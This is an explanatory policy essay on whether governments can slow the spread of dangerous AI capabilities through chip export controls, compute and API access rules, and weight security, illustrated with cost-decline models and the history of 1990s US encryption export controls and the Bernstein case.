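# Can states stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading? Export controls, access controls and monitoring under different kinds of government

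## What spreads, and what a state needs in order to restrict it

An AI capability proliferates when it spreads to more states, organisations or individuals, whether by copying, purchase, theft or independent development. Governments try to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, meaning those that could help someone cause large-scale harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or assisting with a biological weapon. Their best-known tool is the export control, which requires a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge can go to certain countries, people or uses. Since 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict shipments of the most advanced AI chips to China. Governments have also tried or considered limits on renting computing power, accessing particular models and publishing models for anyone to download. Whether such limits can work depends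 on what is spreading and what the state imposing them can do.

### One capability and the routes to it

One example of a dangerous capability is finding and exploiting flaws in software. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to crash a machine or take control of it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at this work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training set the model to work overnight and had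 a complete exploit in the morning.

Anthropic had not trained the model for any of this. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so a government cannot easily forbid the dangerous part and leave the rest alone. The same ability helps people repair software, so Anthropic first gave the model to a limited group of companies and open-source developers. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building exploits as a primary reason for holding back a general release.

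A criminal group or hostile state that wants the same ability could build its own model, but it would need compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips. Chips are well suited to regulation. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, quotes an earlier description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A government can license the sale of a chip and check its location afterwards, either by sending an inspector or by having the chip exchange signals with trusted servers, since the time a signal takes to go out and back limits how far away the chip can be. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges such checks feasible at a "non-trivial" cost, with significant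 shortcomings. Finding a smuggled chip does not bring it back, but the smuggler cannot copy it.

Instead of buying chips, a customer can rent remote access to them, using them in a data centre over a network without ever possessing them. The data centre's owner can check who the customer is and close the account, and a government can require the owner to do both. Barnett recommends that states limit direct sales to small buyers and promote renting instead, because the hardware then stays in a few large sites that inspectors can find. However, a customer who has already trained a model can take it away as a file.

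Many attackers do not need to train a model, because they can use API access to send requests to one that runs on its developer's servers. This kind of spread is the easiest for a government to reverse. The developer can monitor for misuse, tighten safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model, and the government can order it to do so. But users keep any exploits they have already obtained, and the real customer may get access through a reseller instead of directly from the developer.

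A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model without the developer. According to Barnett, the weights of the top downloadable models come to about one terabyte, and a single cluster of a few chips can run a leading model. Weights can be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but it warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A thief avoids the research and its expense, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, and can remove many of the safeguards with a little further training. Developers can also publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. A government can set security standards against theft and try to forbid publication, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.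 Even if a developer deleted a model it had never published, it would struggle to prove it, because ordinary training already scatters many copies across many chips. Barnett, who notes this, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

In distillation, one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's. The new model acquires some of the original's abilities, which makes it a rough substitute for a copy. This takes API access and some compute, but does not require stealing the original's weights. A government can press developers to look for suspicious bulk querying and can punish the firms responsible, but cutting off a firm's account does not remove the abilities its model has already acquired.

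Finally, a rival can hire researchers who know how to train such a model, or read what they have published, and a government cannot withdraw a method once people have learned it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) estimates that if the leading groups neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would know only what the open-source community knows, which might put them several months behind. Barnett thinks the number of people able to advance the frontier is still small enough for governments to track them and interview them about their work. That would fail if the researchers moved to a country that refused to cooperate, and it would heavily burden ordinary science.

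These routes work side by side, and a simple model shows why that matters. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives each route a rate, its chance per unit of time of delivering an adequate substitute for the restricted model. The actor gets the capability when the first route succeeds. If the routes are independent and their rates constant, the rates add up:

$$\lambda_i=\sum_j \lambda_{ij}, \qquad \text{expected wait}=\frac{1}{\lambda_i}$$

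Here λ<sub>ij</sub> is the rate at which actor i succeeds by route j. To use invented numbers, an actor with three routes, each with a rate of 0.3 a year, takes about 13 months on average to succeed. If a government closes one route completely, the average rises to 20 months, and if it closes two, to 40. So the same effort adds more delay when few routes remain open. This calculation probably overstates the delay, because an actor that cannot buy chips may spend the money on renting them.

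Withholding a model therefore delays only those who have no other way to get a comparable capability. A foreign intelligence service may have several, while the volunteers who maintain a widely used piece of software may have none. In that case, the restriction holds back defenders more than the adversary it was aimed at. Commey does not conclude that developers should publish their models. Casual attackers also lack alternatives, and publication would give them almost the whole capability at once, with no way to take it back.

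### Governance capacity

Governance capacity is a state's practical ability to make a rule, learn who breaks it and enforce it. *What Is Governance?* (Fukuyama, 2013) defines governance similarly, as the ability to make and enforce rules and deliver services "regardless of whether that government is democratic or not". Capacity varies so much within one state that Fukuyama would ideally measure it agency by agency. For US AI exports, the relevant agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces most export controls.

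A state first needs the legal authority to restrict what spreads. A power to license chip shipments does not necessarily cover a foreign customer who rents the chips, or a file on a public website.

The agency also needs people. The congressional auditor GAO found that funded positions across BIS rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that its enforcement unit had 299 positions, with 25 officials stationed overseas, up from the 12 that Axios (2025) had reported a year earlier. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked to raise these to 669 and 65, and described the unit's resources as "spread too thin". He had an incentive to say so because he was asking for money, but reporting on the licensing side also suggests that BIS is short of staff. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* describes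 staff turnover of nearly 20% and a fall of about a quarter in the number of licences processed.

A state also needs engineers and other technical experts to assess what a product can do before anyone decides whether to license or prosecute. Kessler wanted 38 more positions for them. A government short of such people has to ask the firms it regulates. In March 2026 the US chipmakers' trade association called a proposed duty to track chips "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that representatives of the chip designer Nvidia, which belongs to the association, had privately told him the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for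 confirmation. If Foster's account is right, lawmakers spent months arguing over a technical question that Nvidia could have settled.

A state also needs to find out about violations. BIS relies on trade and licensing records, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures and visits to foreign buyers, according to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers behind the CSET study. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. Each sale tends to leave some paperwork, however, while copying a set of weights onto a drive involves no customs form.

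Finally, the state must be able to compel firms to comply. According to Kessler, BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. The increase suggests that firms now have more to fear, which matters if, as Kessler says, many of them used to treat export controls as a cost of doing business. However, penalty totals do not measure what share of violators BIS catches.

### Two kinds of state power

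A government can have few limits on its power and still be poor at enforcement. In *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that a ruling elite can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory.

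The Chinese emperor had despotic power but not much infrastructural power. In principle he owned all of China and could do anything to anyone in it, but Mann writes that such rulers had difficulty getting at people who were out of their sight. A modern democracy has infrastructural power but not much despotic power. It can tax wages at source, which no state could do before about 1850, but its leaders cannot seize an opponent's property or kill a critic without people calling it a coup. Mann distinguishes four types of state by whether each kind of power is high or low.

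| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval European states) | Bureaucratic (modern capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (ancient Rome, Persia) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

Mann suspected that the authoritarian states lost some reach because of their despotic power, since neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. This single-sentence historical judgement is too slight to support a theory of AI policy, but it is a good reason not to infer a state's capacity from its form of government.

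The distinction applies to centralised states, whose leaders can direct firms and officials with few checks from courts, legislatures or an independent press. China is the main example. Its leaders may be able to stop a company from publishing a model with one order. Whether they would learn that a provincial data centre was quietly reselling access depends on infrastructural power, and Fukuyama mentions a widely held perception that the quality of governance in China varies enormously between levels and functions. A liberal democracy, where elections, courts and individual rights limit what the government may order, can have the opposite problem. Its officials may know who is about to publish a dangerous file but have no lawful way to prevent it.

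*Mann, war, and cyberspace* argues that infrastructural power can serve despotic ends, especially in wartime, but also gives firms and citizens ways to contest the state's plans. A register of everyone who rents large amounts of compute would help a government enforce controls, and would be just as useful for watching its critics.

Mann's definitions cover only a state's power within its own borders. Even a state with a great deal of both kinds of power at home needs foreign governments and companies to act on its behalf if it wants to keep a capability from spreading abroad.

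### What "feasible" can mean

People who disagree about whether restriction is feasible often have different goals in mind. The most demanding goal is complete denial, which requires closing every route by which any untrusted actor could ever get the capability. Chips are the most traceable item among these routes, yet Feldgoise told Tavenner that preventing chip smuggling completely "would be impossible", and that the aim is to detect and disrupt the large smuggling rings.

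Delaying the spread of a capability is a more modest goal than stopping it. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research organisation RAND, concludes that export controls and rules on rented compute can do this only for a limited time, because the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall. In mid-2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the best open-weight models it tested performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI calls this gap "preparation time". According to Commey, the delay helps only if defenders finish installing their protection before the adversary finds a substitute and before the developer releases the model to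 everyone. Carlini and colleagues reported that, after about a month of testing, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

A control might also succeed by keeping the number of holders small. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Herzog, 2025) credits the nuclear non-proliferation regime with containing the weapons to nine states. Few people would call the regime pointless because it didn't stop those nine. The comparison makes AI controls look more effective than they are, though, because a state has to build each warhead, while a model held by a single developer can be published once and then used by anyone with a few suitable chips.

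The least demanding goal is early warning, where the government learns of the capability in time to respond but does not stop it from spreading. Barnett proposes that AI developers report their models' capabilities, their incidents and their stocks of hardware, with legal protection for whistleblowers and possibly on-site inspectors. Barnett concedes that test scores translate poorly into levels of risk, so officials might not recognise a warning when they receive it.

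### Four questions for each case

Attempts at restriction differ so much that it helps to ask the same questions about each. Did the government control a chip, a machine for making chips, a service, a file or an idea? What harm did the control do, such as lost sales, slower research, weaker defences or lost liberties, and who bore it? Did it need the cooperation of domestic companies, allied governments or rivals? And does the evidence show that it worked?

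The fourth question is usually the hardest, because successful evasion leaves little trace. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Court cases and journalists have exposed just over ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum, and researchers have to model the rest. Feldgoise compares the problem to an iceberg. It matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of it is underwater, and nobody knows which.

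## Why a control on a fixed capability weakens with time

Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls to chips that perform more operations per dollar and better algorithms that need fewer operations to reach the same result. A government that tried in 2017 to limit who could train such a program would have had to police far more people by 2021, because anyone with $5 could afford to train one.

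Dangerous capabilities can get cheaper in the same way as harmless ones like photo labelling. The level of skill that worries a government stays the same, while the price of reaching it drops.

### The RAND model

Sytsma's RAND study turns this into a simple economic model. An actor wants to acquire a capability if its value to that actor exceeds the cost of acquiring it. The cost falls over time as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more and more actors want the capability. The governments running the control will tolerate only a certain amount of access and have to hold back everyone beyond that. The control fails if this eventually takes more effort than they can sustain.

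As an invented example, suppose that a capability costs $1 billion at first and that six untrusted groups would pay that much. If the cost falls sixfold a year, it is $28 million after two years, and perhaps 100 groups would pay. A government with enough investigators to watch 50 groups could watch all six at the start but only half of the 100 two years later, even though it never relaxed a rule.

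A government can respond with export controls and rules on rented compute, which make the capability more expensive to acquire. According to Sytsma, this matters most for actors near the margin. In the example, doubling the initial cost to $2 billion deters a group that would pay $1.5 billion, but not one that would pay $5 billion. A group with $10 million could not afford the capability at either price. Sytsma also recommends enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Software that screens every customer of a large data centre company might qualify, since it costs little more to run for 10,000 customers than for 1,000, whereas the cost of sending inspectors to each buyer rises with the number of buyers.

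Failure is not inevitable in this model, because several conditions have to hold at once and policy can influence most of them.

### How much time a higher cost buys

A short calculation gives a sense of how much time a control can buy by raising the cost. Suppose that a capability costs C today and that the cost falls by a factor of r every year. After t years it costs C/r<sup>t</sup>. An actor willing to pay V waits until the cost has come down to V, which takes ln(C/V)/ln(r) years. If a control multiplies the cost by k, the actor has to wait for kC to come down to V instead. The difference between the two waits is the delay:

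$$\text{delay}=\frac{\ln(kC/V)}{\ln r}-\frac{\ln(C/V)}{\ln r}=\frac{\ln k}{\ln r}\ \text{years}$$

A control that raises the price adds the same delay for every actor that could not yet afford the capability, whatever the starting cost or the actor's budget. An actor that could already afford it is delayed less, or not at all if it can also afford the higher price.

Barnett reports published estimates of r for the compute needed to reach a given capability, ranging from 3 to 60. The table gives the delay for both extremes and for a middle value of 6. It is an illustration, not a forecast for any actual control.

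| Annual fall in cost | Control doubles the cost | Control multiplies it by 10 | Control multiplies it by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 15 months | 31 months |
| 60-fold | 2.0 months | 6.7 months | 13 months |

The delay from a control grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which it raises an actor's costs. If the cost of a capability falls sixfold each year, doubling that cost delays the actor by 4.6 months, and the government must double it again to add another 4.6. Smugglers' fees and inflated prices might plausibly double what an actor pays for chips, but multiplying it by 100 would take something much closer to a blockade.

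The formula doesn't apply if a control completely blocks an actor, because it assumes that everyone can get the capability at some price. If nobody will sell to an actor, it has to wait until it can get the capability another way. For example, a developer may publish the weights of a comparable model, and the cost would then drop within a day instead of falling steadily.

A control on chips may also change r, which the formula treats as independent of the control. Pilz and his coauthors cite an estimate that the performance AI chips deliver per dollar doubles about every two years, or grows 1.4-fold a year. Combined with a sixfold annual improvement in algorithms, this cuts costs about 8.5-fold a year. An actor stuck with old chips gets only the sixfold reduction from algorithms. If the capability costs 100 times what this actor can pay, the wait is 31 months instead of 26, even if the control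 doesn't change the price of the old chips.

### What the estimates of falling cost measure

The middle value of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who estimated how fast the compute needed to train a model of given capability is falling. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, and placed all the models and tests on one scale. A model's score depends on how far its capability exceeds the difficulty of the test. They then related capability to training compute:

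$$C_m=s\ln F_m+b,\qquad \text{annual fall in compute}=e^{\Delta b/s}=e^{0.297/0.168}\approx 6$$

Here C<sub>m</sub> is a model's capability and F<sub>m</sub> is its training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used. The slope s is how much capability increases with extra compute when the algorithms and data stay the same. The term b is the quality of the algorithms, measured as the capability that compute does not account for. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year.

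The slope is the weak point because Ho and his coauthors had enough data to estimate it for only three families of Meta's Llama models. Llama 2 alone implies that the compute requirement falls fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1 alone implies twentyfold. The full range runs from a factor of 1 a year, meaning no progress, to a factor of 50. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9. They also left out distilled models, whose training benefits from compute that somebody else used. For an actor who can distil a foreign model, the compute requirement may therefore fall faster than these figures suggest.

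The compute needed for a fixed capability may fall much more slowly for a small group training its own model from scratch. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms save the same share of compute at every scale, because they had too little data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual innovations in small training runs and concluded that the savings depend heavily on scale. For a run of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, ten years of progress might have cut the compute requirement only 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field as a whole. Spread evenly over the decade, those reductions are 1.35-fold and 2.7-fold a year. At the slower rate, a control that doubled the cost of training would delay the group by 28 months instead of about 8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*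 (2026) describes a similar result, in which only a factor of 2.6 of the 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 did not depend on scale.

This helps a government worried about hobbyists who train their own models. It helps less against a company or a state that can afford a large training run. If the company then publishes the weights, hobbyists get the benefit of scale without paying for the run.

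Progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gain it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. A yearly average hides such jumps. A control could remain effective for several years and then lose most of its effect when one new design spreads.

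Other estimates concern the cost of running a model, which matters to actors who can buy access to one or have already downloaded it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

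Roodman and Bye also found that the fall in price slows, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold two years later. If a control doubled the price of access, the formula would give a delay of about two months at the first rate and more than five at the second. Such a control therefore delays access least just after a capability appears, when defenders are least prepared. Part of the early fall may be commercial, though, as Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors arrive.

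Estimates of how fast the cost of running AI models at a given level of performance falls vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a rate of 3.2-fold a year for open-weight models on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used posted prices for 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. The price per completed task, however, stopped falling because newer models write out long chains of reasoning and the customer pays for all of it.

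Someone who wants a working exploit probably cares more about the price of a finished task than the price of a test answer. That would make me wary of putting 13 into the formula if the formula weren't already so rough. Zhu's index, for example, changes by two thirds of its annual fall when the calculation leaves out tests that models may have seen in training.

### Fixed compute thresholds

Falling costs especially weaken rules that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points out that the order cited dangers such as biological weapons and hacking, but its threshold was a count of operations.

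A compute threshold becomes a worse measure of capability over time. If compute requirements fall sixfold a year, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train in late 2023 can be matched three years later with about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which is close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The later model would be just as capable but far below the threshold. Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

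Barnett, whose plan for restraining AI depends on a compute threshold, accepts that governments would have to keep lowering it. Each reduction brings smaller clusters and more owners under inspection, and the approach fails if a single consumer graphics card can ever train a catastrophically dangerous model. A developer might also split one large run across several clusters too small to be monitored, or make a modest model more capable by letting it run longer on each problem. Barnett therefore wants governments to restrict some research into more efficient training as well, which is far more intrusive than inspecting large data centres.

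Some specialised systems would fall below any realistic compute threshold. Gupta and Reddie describe small models that the Ukrainian military runs on modest hardware, and a Chinese dataset for training software to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Pilz and his coauthors mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took only about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train. They expect similar tools to matter for biological weapons. Gupta and Reddie would prefer rules based on what a system can do, checked with regularly updated tests, but officials would need to be able to trust those tests.

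A threshold is still useful for deciding whom to watch. Most dangerous capabilities probably appear first in the largest general-purpose models, so a threshold near the frontier identifies the few developers whose models need testing. That threshold has to rise as the frontier advances, while one meant to keep a particular capability scarce has to fall, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

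### Why leaders can stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues explain why the companies that developed a capability may keep their lead even as it keeps getting cheaper. In their model, a developer's money buys a certain number of operations, which produce a certain level of performance. When chips or algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, which they call the access effect. The same improvement also lets a given budget buy more performance, which they call the performance effect.

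Imagine a large AI company, a medium-sized firm and an individual, none of whom can yet build a model with some dangerous ability. As efficiency improves, the large company is the first to build one. The medium-sized firm follows, and eventually the individual does too, but by then the large company has a much stronger model.

Leading AI developers also increase their spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. With algorithms also improving sixfold a year, what these developers can achieve with their compute grows 30-fold annually, compared with about 8.5-fold for an actor with a fixed budget. Companies also widen the gap by keeping many of their best methods secret. The commentator Anton Leicht expects abilities at the level of Claude Mythos to be very cheap in a year, but does not expect the next Mythos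 to cost less than the first.

A lead of this kind can help defenders, because a company with a stronger model can look for software flaws before attackers with weaker models find them. But an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the attack. The lead also matters less where performance reaches a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program now adds little. Even without a useful lead, defenders may be able to run more copies of their models than attackers can.

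In biology, a large lead in AI capability may not be enough for defence. Pilz and his coauthors warn that a very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. They want governments to prepare early to restrict capabilities that favour the attacker so heavily.

### What the time is for

How far governments should go to slow the spread of dangerous AI capabilities depends on what they can do with the delay. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues for non-proliferation. Helen Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that under this plan, governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard the weights of models that people could misuse, and technical safeguards would make those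 models less useful to attackers. The argument for the plan is that terrorists and others will try to use AI for mass harm, that societies cannot reliably stop them today, and that one success could kill thousands or millions of people.

Toner, a researcher at CSET, agrees with nearly all of that but thinks indefinite denial is the wrong goal, mainly because the cost of a fixed capability falls over time. In her analogy, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would grow more invasive and less effective. AI may be moving in that direction quickly. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less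 behind the frontier.

Toner proposes that governments treat the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". They could use it to help power and water companies improve their security, to screen orders for synthetic DNA, or to stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines faster. She supports limited efforts to lengthen the buffer, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while. Better forecasting would lengthen it too, because defenders could start earlier.

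Toner and the advocates of non-proliferation disagree less than their slogans suggest. Toner finds that many of these advocates, when pressed, want to delay the open release of new capabilities by a year or two. She thinks chip controls can realistically limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but can't stop someone from putting eight in a basement. The two sides disagree mainly about controls that are supposed to last. On these, Toner has the stronger case, because even a tenfold increase in cost delays access by only 15 months at the middle estimate.

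She acknowledges that her alternative could also fail. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. A short buffer helps little if the defence takes a decade to build.

Sytsma also wants governments to use the time to work on defences and on the other things needed to turn an AI capability into harm, which may stay scarce after the models have spread. Biology has obvious candidates, such as the synthetic DNA that Toner wants suppliers to screen. An equivalent is harder to find for cyberattacks, because an attacker with a capable model needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. Defenders against cyberattacks have to repair the software itself before the time runs out.

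## US encryption controls in the 1990s and the constitutional limits on restricting software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The method is mathematical, and once it is written as software, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1990s, the United States tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad by classing encryption software as a munition. It did not drop most of its export controls on encryption until January 2000.

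US intelligence agencies relied on reading foreign communications. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the best-known lawsuit over the controls, the Ninth Circuit quoted a State Department official who feared that the spread of encryption would help foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers hide what they were saying.

### What needed a licence

The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key, because an attacker may have to try every possible value. Each extra bit doubles the number of values. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. From 1992, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys had 40 bits or fewer. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore produced a version with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everyone else.

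The rules defined "export" so broadly that they also covered academics. Putting source code, the human-readable text of a program, on a website that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it. Other software was exempt if it was already public, came from basic research or was available from foreign suppliers, but these exemptions did not cover encryption software. A researcher could print encryption code in a book without a licence but needed one to send the same code abroad on a floppy disk.

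The government loosened the controls in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. The rules of January 2000 let them export most retail products of any strength after a technical review. The same rules let anyone post public encryption source code after notifying the government.

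### Why the controls gave way

Free copying did the most obvious damage to the export controls. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for years without bringing charges. Supporters later printed PGP's source code in books, exported them legally and scanned the pages back into a computer.

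Foreign programmers, over whom US licensing officials had no authority, could also write their own encryption software. PGP itself used a cipher designed in Switzerland, and in 2000 the US government picked a Belgian design as its new encryption standard.

US companies had to maintain two versions of their products and compete abroad with the weaker one. The National Association of Manufacturers joined the American Civil Liberties Union in a brief in the *Bernstein* case. Some companies kept quieter, and the Ninth Circuit's opinion cites a 1996 National Research Council report in which vendors said they had an incentive to hide their dissatisfaction because they depended on the officials who granted licences.

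The effect of the lawsuits is harder to judge. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), written days after the Ninth Circuit ruled against the government, predicted that the decision, if it survived, would force the government to rethink the whole policy. The White House announced the relaxation four months later, but no court had forced it to, because the order against the government was on hold during the appeal. The lawsuit also concerned source code, while most companies wanted to sell finished products. I think that copying and foreign supply made the controls ineffective against anyone determined, and that lost sales gave the government a strong reason to abandon them. The lawsuits probably mattered most for the freedom to publish source code.

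The controls had some effect while they lasted. Large companies obeyed them, so many people abroad used weak encryption simply because it came with their software. The controls also left a security problem. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade encryption, which was by then easy to break.

### Bernstein's lawsuit

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. It built a cipher out of a one-way hash function, a routine that condenses data in a way that is hard to reverse. The export rules covered ciphers but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this was absurd because a hash function could easily be turned into a cipher, and he devised Snuffle partly to demonstrate that.

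Bernstein wanted to publish a paper, two programs written in C and a set of instructions in English. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything by itself, because he had left out the hash function. The State Department told him that he needed a licence for all three. After he sued, it said that the paper had never needed one.

Bernstein argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it happens. American courts presume that prior restraints violate the Constitution's First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. They do so partly because officials who can refuse permission can easily disguise censorship, and because people who need permission start to censor themselves.

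The district court ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 it held that source code was speech, and in December it held that the State Department's licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. In 1997 it reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's new rules.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but on narrower grounds. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code is different because it can control a computer. Fletcher pointed out that a computer cannot run source code until it is compiled into object code, the machine-readable version. She added that speech does not lose its protection just because it also has a practical function.

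The licensing scheme then failed for two reasons. It gave officials almost unlimited discretion, because they could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. It also lacked safeguards, since officials could avoid the 90-day deadline for a decision by referring an application to the President, and applicants could not appeal to a court. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because nearly everyone who exports encryption code does so for its function rather than to communicate ideas.

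The decision lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government let Bernstein post his paper and code before the panel could rule (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). The rehearing became moot, so *Bernstein* binds no court, although judges still cite its reasoning.

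Two other appeals courts left precedents that treat code as speech but allow the government to restrict it in some cases. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit also treated code as speech, but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

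### Algorithms and weights

A government could try to keep a dangerous AI model from spreading by restricting publication of the model's weights or of the research behind it. Mark and Scher (2025) examined how US courts might treat each restriction in *Governing AI R&D*. They consider both to be sound policies, so they have some reason to look for a legal way to impose them.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model. People write these algorithms in a readable programming language, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses, much as cryptographers did with code like Bernstein's. Mark and Scher see weights as different and compare them to object code, because nobody discusses a model's billions or trillions of numbers one by one and the numbers serve as instructions to a machine.

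Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, agrees about weights. He compares a few lines of Python that define a toy model with the model's weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't tell what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it by computer.

The comparison with object code settles less than Mark and Scher suggest. The Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code because Bernstein had not tried to publish any, although they write that the court declined to protect it. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit presumed that even object code is protected when one programmer shares it with another. A laboratory that released weights for other researchers to study might make a similar argument.

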